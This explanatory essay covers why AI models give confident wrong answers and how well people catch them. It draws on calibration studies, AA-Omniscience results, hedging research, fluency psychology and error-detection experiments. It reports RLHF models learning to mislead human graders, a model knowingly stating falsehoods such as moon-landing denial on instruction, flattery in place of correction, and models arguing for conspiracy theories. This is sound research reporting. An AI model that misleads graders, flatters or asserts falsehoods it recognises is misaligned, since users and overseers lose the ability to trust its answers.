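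In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup caused much of this. The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and because the reward model had no way to check its answers, training could reward little besides plausible arguments.

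They reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model, the full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the task-specific version or repeat the human study. On the programming task they found milder faults, including that the code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

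Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they object to using these experiments as evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. The percentages in the table still show that people accepted more wrong answers from those models. Together with the rerun, they suggest that training produces persuasive errors when the grader can't check the facts, and that it can improve accuracy when the grader can.

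### Calibration before and after post-training

Post-training also changes the probabilities inside the model. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compares the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions with the share it got right. The two matched well after pretraining, and reinforcement learning made the match worse.

Newer work mostly confirms this. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Accuracy moved by at most three percentage points in either direction, but the expected calibration error rose sharply in all seven models, including these four:

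| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

If the larger Gemma model was overconfident throughout, an error of 0.48 at 48% accuracy means its average confidence was about 96%. It would then have been close to certain on nearly every question, although it got more than half of them wrong.

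*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a smaller effect in six pairs of models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. Ordinary chatbots use both instruction tuning and a chat template, which marks which words come from the user and which from the model. Adding the template raised calibration error by another 2.7%.

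The damage to calibration seems to depend on the kind of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the same Mistral model, measuring confidence by how often a model's answers to the same question had the same meaning. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with direct preference optimization, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much worse. Unlike preference training, predicting text rewards a model for accurate probabilities, whether the text comes from the internet or from example answers.

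The same paper found that base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to harm calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a model's own confidence as the reward and improved calibration without lowering accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice tests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the usual decline in calibration to the priorities of developers, who generally don't measure it and so don't train for it.

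### Doubt that doesn't reach the text

A model can have information about its own errors that doesn't show in its wording. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity, and its replies to questions about its own answers, helped predict whether those answers were right. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express uncertainty, the hedged answers were also wrong more often. Some of the uniform tone therefore comes from models leaving out doubt they could have expressed.

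Models still express too little doubt when asked for it. In the 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues also told the four models how the test would score abstentions. The models abstained more often as the required confidence rose, so they could adjust to the scoring to some degree. But at the thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still answered so many questions wrongly that they would have scored better by abstaining every time.

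Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the RLHF model's internal activity and did little better than chance. They had built their detector by contrasting "yes" and "no" replies to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and it had worked on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Its failure on ordinary mistakes doesn't show that the RLHF model had no internal sign of them, because a detector trained on actual errors might have found one.

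The chat format can also distort the internal signal. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation attributes it to them than when it attributes it to the user.

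## How often are current models wrong without showing doubt?

Researchers have several ways to measure how often models are wrong without showing doubt. Some, like Zhou and colleagues, take the answers that sound certain and count the errors among them. Others look at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and count how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Still others measure the accuracy of the answers that contain each hedge or booster.

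### Knowing more and declining less

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests how often models guess when they don't know. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and each has a short, exact answer. The models can't search the web, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

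The test produces a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate counts hedged errors as well as confident ones, and it is easy to misread as the chance that an answer is wrong.

A model's hallucination rate can rise even if it makes no new mistakes, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it either gets wrong or declines. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. Its successor makes the same 30 mistakes but correctly answers 24 of the questions the first model declined, leaving 6 declined. Its hallucination rate is 30/36, or 83%.

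The new model's answers are wrong less often (30 of 94, or 32%) than the old model's (30 of 70, or 43%). But the new model abstains on only 6 of the 36 questions it can't answer correctly, compared with 30 of 60 for the old model.

### Where the newest models stand

Real models differ in the same way. The table below combines the launch results from November 2025 with two later sets. The GPT-5.5 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of about April 2026, and the last two rows come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test that the company launched in October 2026. Some percentages are calculated from the published, rounded scores, and the last column leaves out partly correct answers.

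| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high), Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

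Claude 4.5 Haiku declined most of the questions and had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same share as for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 answered many more questions correctly than GPT-5 and gave fewer wrong answers, but it declined an even smaller share of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one rather than declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right but makes about a fifth as many errors. Its sister model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which implies that it gets fewer than half the questions right.

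That net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. On the original questions, the best net score was 4.8 in November 2025 (Claude 4.1 Opus), 33 in about April 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44 in about September, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first.

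Easier questions can't explain the high scores on v1.1. Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. Memorization doesn't seem to explain the high scores either. Across 86 models, the average score on the questions the company has published differed by only 0.2 points from the average on those it has kept private.

These figures are a poor guide to the error rate in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Models probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions. But ordinary users don't tell models to decline to answer when unsure, so models may guess more often than they did in the test.

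Developers run the same test themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on pre-release testing, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights but have different safeguards. On the published questions, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a net score of 46. The gap between 57 and 46 must come from the safeguards, the choice of questions or the way each company ran the test.

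In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 invented or misreported the contents of files and earlier messages less often than previous models did, but it was more likely to write something it had identified as false. When the developer's instructions called for it, the model sometimes claimed that the moon landing was fake. Its reasoning text described the claim as untrue but the harm as low. Tests of factual knowledge miss such errors because the model already has the correct information.

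*Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for declining to answer instead of answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis now rewards the two separately in its overall index, where accuracy counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This partly addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint that popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", though accuracy still counts for twice as much.

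### Does a hedge keep its meaning?

AA-Omniscience doesn't record whether a wrong answer began with "I think" or "certainly". *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* measured how often answers containing each of various such phrases were right, for seven models including GPT-4o. It tested whether, for example, a model whose "fairly certain" answers were right 80% of the time on one set of questions was also right about 80% of the time when it used that phrase on another set.

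They were roughly as accurate when the new questions came from the same dataset, with an average calibration error of 8 percentage points, but the error rose to 18 points when the questions came from a different one. The datasets included medical exam questions, legal cases and school arithmetic, so someone who had learned what "fairly certain" meant in arithmetic could easily misjudge it in medicine.

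Answers with a given marker tended to be right more often on datasets where the model was more accurate overall. The reliability of a hedged answer therefore depended partly on how hard the subject was for the model, which the reader couldn't tell from the wording. Strong warnings were also rare, since only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a frequently used marker whose answers were right less than 10% of the time.

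The more accurate models used uncertainty markers more consistently, which gave some reason to expect improvement. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. It compared markers with the model's internal confidence rather than its accuracy. To estimate that confidence, the researchers repeated each question and counted how many new answers contradicted the original. If 2 out of 10 did, the confidence was 0.8. A marker's value was the average confidence of all the sentences that contained it.

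For GPT-5, the value of a marker such as "perhaps" differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by an average of 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets. The differences were smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its markers also differed very little from one another. If "perhaps" and "very likely" stand for nearly the same confidence, their values carry over easily between subjects, but readers learn almost nothing from which one the model uses.

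Most models' markers ranked in a fairly consistent order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from counting the absence of a hedge as a marker. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for one small Qwen model. For most of these models, whether a sentence has a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has. A reader would do better to treat any hedge as a reason to check than to weigh "probably" against "possibly".

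Liu and Cohan told the models to use a marker when uncertain. The models in Zhou and colleagues' 2023 study seldom used such markers unless asked, so readers may see fewer hedges in ordinary answers than in Liu and Cohan's study.

### Summaries that drop the limits

A model can also remove error cues that a human writer put in. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries over a year from ten models, which they had summarize abstracts and articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* (2025) reports that six of the ten models systematically made broader claims than the original texts, and that in the worst case 73% of summaries contained an inaccurate conclusion.

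Many of the changes were small. For example, "The treatment was effective in this study" became "The treatment is effective", which turns a result from one group of patients into a claim about future patients. The original wording would have prompted a careful reader to ask who the patients were, but the summary gives no sign that the finding came from a single study.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared human and chatbot summaries of the same research texts and found that the chatbots were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralize. Asking the chatbots to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the chance of an overgeneralized conclusion. The newer models tested, such as ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, did worse overall than the older ones, while Claude did best. All of these models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

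In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* described a Yale School of Medicine study in which clinical notes drafted by AI often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had a symptom. A reader who has only the note can't tell that these details are missing.

### Search tools in March 2025

A model with web access may still not admit when it has failed to find something. In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Nolan (2025) reported in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* that the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%.

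ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles. It signaled doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Even if all 15 of those replies were wrong, the other 119 errors showed no doubt, so at least 64% of the 185 replies that showed no doubt were wrong. Microsoft's Copilot was the exception among the eight tools, declining more questions than it answered.

The task was unusually demanding because a reply had to identify one particular article, although an ordinary search engine could often find it from the excerpt. The tools have also changed since then. Axios wrote in 2026 that connecting models to documents had begun to make them more accurate, but gave no figure. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure that improvement, because its models answer from memory.

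### Are errors rarer but harder to spot?

The same Axios article suggests that AI tools may be hallucinating less, but that their remaining errors are harder to notice because the language is polished and confident. Results on AA-Omniscience support the first half of that claim. GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions wrong in November 2025, GPT-5.5 answered 37% wrong the following April, and Gemini 4 Carbon later answered only about 5% wrong on the revised test. However, Mythos 5.1 made more errors than Mythos 5. The test also uses short factual questions, so these results don't show that long summaries or search results have improved as much.

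For the second half, Axios offers examples but no measurements. A book about AI and truth contained several invented or misattributed quotes, and a reporter who covered AI lost his job over other such quotes. These cases show that people who know the subject well can miss errors, but not that they miss more than they used to. Axios also cites a Harvard study in which a model responded to consultants' objections with flattery and other persuasion instead of correcting itself. That may make an error harder to expose, but Axios mentions no comparison with older models.

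A proper test would show people errors from older and newer models under the same conditions and count how many they caught. Wen and colleagues came close to this by comparing models before and after RLHF, but flaws in their training setup make the results weak evidence about commercial models.

"Harder to spot" could also mean either that a larger share of errors is hard to spot or that readers miss more errors overall. Suppose an old model makes 20 errors in 100 answers, 10 of them obvious, and a new one makes 12, 3 of them obvious. The share of errors that are hard to spot has risen from 50% to 75%, but their number has fallen from 10 to 9, so a reader who catches only the obvious ones is left with slightly fewer mistakes.

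## Why does easily read text seem true?

Whether readers catch an error depends partly on how the sentence feels to read. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information *processing fluency*. Readers notice this ease but usually can't tell where it comes from. The print may be clear, they may have met the claim before, or it may fit what they already know. When they are deciding whether the claim is true, they tend to treat the ease as evidence that it is, a shortcut called the *fluency heuristic*. A clearly printed claim can therefore seem a little more convincing, even though few people would agree that clear print makes a claim true.

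### Repetition, print and rhyme

The oldest evidence comes from experiments on repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave college students three lists of 60 plausible statements, two weeks apart, and asked them to rate how true each one was from 1 to 7. The students were unlikely to know whether the statements were true (one was that the first air force base opened in New Mexico). Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7. Ratings of the other statements stayed about the same.

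Repeating a statement makes people somewhat more likely to believe it, which is called the *illusory truth effect*. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues estimated its average size at between about 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Repetition alone seldom determines whether people believe a statement.

Repeating a false statement can make it more believable even to people who know the right answer. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found this with statements such as "A sari is the name of the short plaid skirt worn by Scots", even among people who could name the kilt when asked. The effect can also persist after a warning. In a 1979 study, people rated repeated statements as truer even after the experimenter had told them that repetition had nothing to do with truth.

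But repetition might persuade for a different reason. A student who half remembers a statement may assume she read it somewhere reliable. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, avoided this problem by changing only the color of the print, which gave people no information about whether a statement was true and no reason to think they had seen it before. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, in colors that were easy or hard to read. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easy ones significantly more often.

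McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found a similar effect with rhyme. People rated unfamiliar sayings such as "Woes unite foes" as more accurate than unrhymed versions with the same meaning, such as "Woes unite enemies". The difference disappeared when the researchers told people to separate what a saying claimed from how poetic it was. That warning may have worked better than the one about repetition because readers can easily notice a rhyme and discount it. Readers find it much harder to tell how much of a claim's appeal comes from having seen it before.

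### When ease is a good sign

The ease of processing a statement can be evidence of its truth in everyday life, though not in experiments where researchers choose the colors and repeat false statements as often as true ones. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* that relying on fluency is justified if people meet true statements more often than false ones. People mostly say what they believe, and many of their everyday beliefs are correct. Their errors also tend to differ. If 80 of 100 people give the right year for an event and the other 20 give a dozen different years, the right year will soon be the most familiar.

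The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often true statements feel easy than false ones do:

odds of truth, given ease = odds of truth beforehand × P(easy | true) / P(easy | false)

Suppose half the claims a reader meets are true, and 70% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones feel easy to read. Out of 100 claims, 35 true ones and 20 false ones feel easy, so an easy claim has a 64% chance of being true, which is better than the 50% she would get by guessing. Judging truth by ease fails for familiar false claims, such as popular myths or misleading claims about heavily advertised products.

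People also seem to learn from experience to treat ease as a sign of truth, and training can reverse that link. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) used feedback on a set of statements to teach some participants that easily processed statements were usually true, and others that they were usually false. When the second group judged new statements, they tended to call the easily processed ones false.

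A chatbot weakens this link because it writes its false claims as smoothly as its true ones. Suppose it makes 100 claims, 60 true and 40 false, and all of them are equally easy to read. Ease of reading then leaves the odds unchanged, so each claim still has a 60% chance of being true. A reader who still multiplies the odds by the old ratio of 70 to 40 will put that chance at about 72%. She trusts every claim too much, and she can't use ease of reading to choose which ones to check.

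Feedback might correct the tendency to believe easily read text, as it did for Unkelbach's participants, but chatbot users often get none. They would also have to learn that ease of reading doesn't indicate whether a statement is true, whereas Unkelbach's participants could learn to treat it as a sign of falsehood.

Familiarity might still help readers notice errors a little, because a claim that contradicts something they have met many times should feel odd however well the chatbot phrases it. But it can't help with rare facts, where language models make many of their errors. For example, most readers have never seen a particular private person's birthday, so every date is equally unfamiliar.

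The effect may also be weaker with a chatbot, because ease seems to matter mainly when it stands out. Dechêne and colleagues (2009), in *Mix me a list*, found that repetition made statements seem truer when a list also contained new ones, but not when every statement was a repeat. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) similarly found that the legibility of a printed statement affected how true it seemed when it differed from the legibility of the statement before. Someone who reads only polished chatbot answers all afternoon may therefore stop noticing the polish. It would be more noticeable to someone who had just been reading a colleague's messy notes.

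### Eloquence is not the same as ease

Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, lists the truth effect among the weaknesses that expose readers to convincing but false text from language models. The classic experiments support this claim only indirectly. Most of them made a statement easier to see or more familiar, but people who call a chatbot "fluent" usually mean that it writes complete, well-connected sentences in the right vocabulary and a suitable tone.

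Eloquent text can be hard to read. "It's Nouakchott" is easier to take in than an elegant paragraph on the history of Mauritania's capital, though the paragraph makes its writer sound better informed. Oppenheimer (2006) found that needlessly long words made a text harder to read and its author seem less intelligent. If eloquence makes a chatbot more credible, that may be partly because readers infer expertise from it. Magnus thinks this inference works for people but not for chatbots.

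The best-known study of eloquence without substance is the Dr Fox lecture. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor to lecture on game theory in the education of physicians and introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behavior. They coached him to be warm and witty but to fill the talk with invented words, contradictions and non sequiturs. Fifty-five educators and mental health professionals saw the lecture live or on film. Most of their ratings were favorable, and nobody exposed him as an impostor.

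The Dr Fox lecture is weak evidence that fluent delivery makes claims seem true. The study had no dull lecturer for comparison, and Dr Fox's impressive introduction may have influenced listeners as much as his delivery did. Listeners also rated the lecture as a whole and were not asked whether they believed any particular claim in it. When Peer and Babad (2014) repeated the study and added a question about learning, audiences still enjoyed the lecture but did not think they had learned much from it.

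Later studies varied delivery and content separately. Abrami, Leventhal and Perry (1982) reviewed about a dozen of them and concluded that expressive delivery had a large effect on students' ratings of the teacher and a small effect on how much they learned. The amount of content in the lecture had a larger effect on learning and a smaller one on ratings.

In *Appearances can be deceiving*, Carpenter and colleagues (2013) compared two short videos of an instructor giving the same explanation in the same words. In one, she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, she slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more of the explanation, but they did not remember more. The explanation was accurate in both videos, so the experiment didn't test whether a smooth delivery makes a false explanation more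 believable.

### Chatbots that are eloquent and wrong

An experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), compared chatbot answers with all four combinations of fluent or curt wording and correct or false content. The participants had all passed a quiz on the subject, so they had some chance of recognizing a false answer. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

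It's tempting to conclude that people didn't notice the errors, but the comparison suggests otherwise. If the errors had gone unnoticed and eloquence had raised the ratings, the eloquent but wrong chatbot would have come out ahead. A tie is what one would see if readers took off points for errors and gave back about as many for style. With invented numbers, the four ratings might look like this:

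| | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 6 | 5 |
| Curt | 5 | 4 |

In this example, readers take a full point off every false answer, but the fluent chatbot with false answers still ties with the curt one with correct answers. The two could also tie if neither style nor accuracy affected the ratings, but then there would be no fluency effect to explain.

Either way, rating a chatbot highly isn't the same as believing its answer. A user might admire a well-written reply and still know that it is wrong, as Dr Fox's later audiences apparently did. Changing the wording also affected more than how easy the answers were to read. A curt answer may be very easy to read but seem rude or lazy, and it usually explains less. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the appeal of eloquence than for the fluency heuristic in the strict sense.

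*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an American experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People who used a more conversational version found the information more credible. A small icon warning of possible mistakes did not make them noticeably more skeptical.

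According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*, the conversational version made small talk, remembered details and typed out its answers gradually, while the other replied instantly and impersonally. None of this makes the claim about ginger easier to understand, and gradual typing, if anything, slows the reader down. Liao and Sundar instead think the effect comes from seeming human, because friendly conversation suppresses a "negative machine heuristic", people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment.

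A rival to explanations based on style is that chatbots persuade people by giving them reasons. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. The model could shift average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it.

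That result fits the idea that smooth prose works equally well for true and false claims. But when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, so that it could no longer invent supporting facts, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. It presumably wrote just as well as before, so its prose alone can't explain most of its earlier success. Costello and colleagues cite other evidence that language models persuade mainly by supplying large amounts of relevant information.

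An AI model can make up a plausible statistic and put it in a well-formed sentence, which gives the reader a reason to believe the false claim and also makes it easy to read. These problems need different remedies, because plainer wording would leave the false statistic in place.

### Does ease hide the error itself?

Ease of reading might affect whether people notice a mistake, as well as how true a claim seems to them. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Song and Schwarz (2008) printed the question in an easy or a difficult font. With the easy font, 88% of people missed the error, compared with 53% with the difficult one. Song and Schwarz suggested that the difficult font made people read more carefully.

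The sample was small, and related findings have replicated poorly. An earlier experiment had suggested that a hard-to-read font helped people solve tricky arithmetic problems, but Meyer and colleagues (2015) found no effect when they combined it with 16 attempts to repeat it. Making chatbot text harder to read is therefore not a promising way to get people to check it.

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 27 people, mostly students, to look for the moment when readers notice or miss an AI error. Each person looked at a picture for six seconds. The picture then disappeared, and a description written by a small Qwen model followed at 0.75 seconds a word. After the last word, the person said whether the description matched the picture. Each of the 60 pictures had one correct sentence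 and one with an error, such as the wrong object, number or action. People judged 84% of the 120 sentences correctly.

When people recognized an error, their brains responded more strongly to the wrong word than to words in correct sentences. The difference began within about 0.2 seconds, in responses usually linked to attention. It continued at around 0.4 seconds, when the brain fits a word's meaning into its context, and at around 0.6 seconds, when it reconsiders a sentence that doesn't fit. The effects were large, with partial eta squared (roughly the share of the remaining variation explained by the type of word) reaching 0.41, 0.39 and 0.55 in the three periods.

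Wrong words that people missed produced no significant difference from correct words in any period or region. Zhu and colleagues suggest that fluent, coherent hallucinations may not trigger the mental processes people use to check facts.

The recordings can't establish that. Participants caught between 86% and 91% of the errors, depending on the type, so each missed only about seven of the 60 false sentences. An average over seven sentences is noisy and could easily hide a real but modest response. Zhu and colleagues calculate that 27 people gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of at least 0.46 standard deviations. The usual formula for a two-sided test gives about 0.56, so they could have missed even a medium-sized effect.

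Zhu and colleagues' attempt to predict errors from the recordings has the same weakness. Software could tell recognized errors from correct words with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. For missed errors against correct words, the AUC was only 0.49 to 0.57. The software also couldn't tell missed errors from recognized ones (0.46 to 0.55), which it should have been able to do if the brain responded to missed errors as it does to correct words. This suggests that there were too few missed errors to learn from. At around 0.4 seconds, the brain's responses to missed errors also did not differ significantly from its responses to recognized ones. Zhu and colleagues think that people may have registered the conflict in meaning without becoming aware of it.

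The experiment also didn't vary fluency. The same model wrote all the sentences, and participants caught most of its errors, so smooth wording can't by itself explain why they missed the rest. They may have forgotten how many birds were in the picture. They were also not especially credulous, since by the same arithmetic they wrongly rejected about 12 of the 60 correct sentences, more than the false ones they accepted. They knew their task was to look for mismatches, while people reading a chatbot's answer for their own purposes may not be looking for them.

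## How well do people tell correct AI answers from wrong ones?

People who have only a chatbot's text to judge by are little better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. One group of about 40 people read GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, and another group of about 40 read PaLM2's. Another 42 people read a small GPT-4o model's answers to trivia questions and were told not to look anything up. All the errors were the models' own, and between 37% and 50% of the answers in each set were wrong.

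| Model | Readers' AUC | AUC of the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.59 | 0.78 |

An AUC of 0.59 means that, given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, a reader favors the right one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of such pairs, so the explanations left out much of the information in those probabilities. All three models are now old, and readers might do better or worse with newer ones.

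The people who read multiple-choice answers also chose an answer of their own. Across this experiment and a second one, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the model was wrong 61% of the time, compared with about half the time overall, so they were somewhat better than chance at picking which answers to doubt. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

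In other experiments, readers only judged each answer right or wrong. The AUC is then the average of the share of right answers a reader accepts and the share of wrong answers she rejects. If she accepts 90% of the right ones and rejects 30% of the wrong ones, her AUC is 0.60.

### Subtle errors and general warnings

An average over all errors doesn't show how much they differ. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general-knowledge questions correctly and then rewrite each answer twice, once with subtle fabrications and once with obvious ones. One correct answer gave a color as white. The subtle version changed it to a "pale violet hue", while the obvious version changed it to a brilliant neon green and added that space agencies were keeping this secret.

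The 419 American participants each saw six correct answers, six with minor errors and six with major ones, and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 5. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. ChatGPT carried a similar notice at the time.

| Errors in the answer | Detected without a warning | Detected with a warning |
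|---|---|---|
| Minor | 25% | 32% |
| Major | 48% | 57% |

A rating of 1 or 2 counted as detecting an error and a 3, "unsure", counted as a miss, so someone who picked ratings at random would detect 40% of the errors. People detected only 25% of the minor errors, but without a warning they still rated answers with minor errors lower on average (3.29) than correct answers (3.98). They often had some doubt about the false answers, but not enough to call them inaccurate.

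The warning did not lower people's ratings of correct answers, about 72% of which they recognized as correct. It appeared with every answer, so it couldn't show which ones were wrong, but it may have worked by making people read more carefully and use what they already knew. It was also a full sentence, which is harder to overlook than the small icon that had little effect in Liao and Sundar's study. Still, people who saw the warning missed about two thirds of the minor errors, and they were just as willing to "like" or share false answers as people who didn't see it.

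### Checking against a source

Reading more carefully helps only if the reader knows something about the subject. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether search results could make up for missing knowledge. The researchers had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write correct and false answers, and gave nine to each of 560 Americans. Some participants saw only the question and answer. Others also saw the top three Google results, and the rest ran a Google search themselves, starting from a query the researchers had typed in. The table gives the average accuracy ratings, again from 1 to 5.

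| Search results | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Found by the participant | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Supplied search results and people's own searches both made people more doubtful of false answers, but only their own searches made them trust correct answers more. The gap in trust between correct answers and those with minor errors grew from 0.32 points without search results to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches.

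Even so, answers with minor errors got an average rating above the midpoint, although about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer. Some people may have skimmed the results. Some results may also have answered the question without mentioning the fabricated detail, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the chatbot got the main point right.

Search results also lowered people's opinion of the model, from 3.55 to about 3.3 on a five-point scale. A company that helps users find errors may therefore get worse reviews.

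People can also use a chatbot to check a claim from somewhere else, but then they have to judge the chatbot's explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to fool readers. Some participants got no help, some got ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some got a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5 had based on those paragraphs.

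Participants judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was also much faster, at about one minute per claim compared with two and a half for the paragraphs. But the averages conceal what happened when GPT-3.5 was wrong:

| Help given | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
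| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
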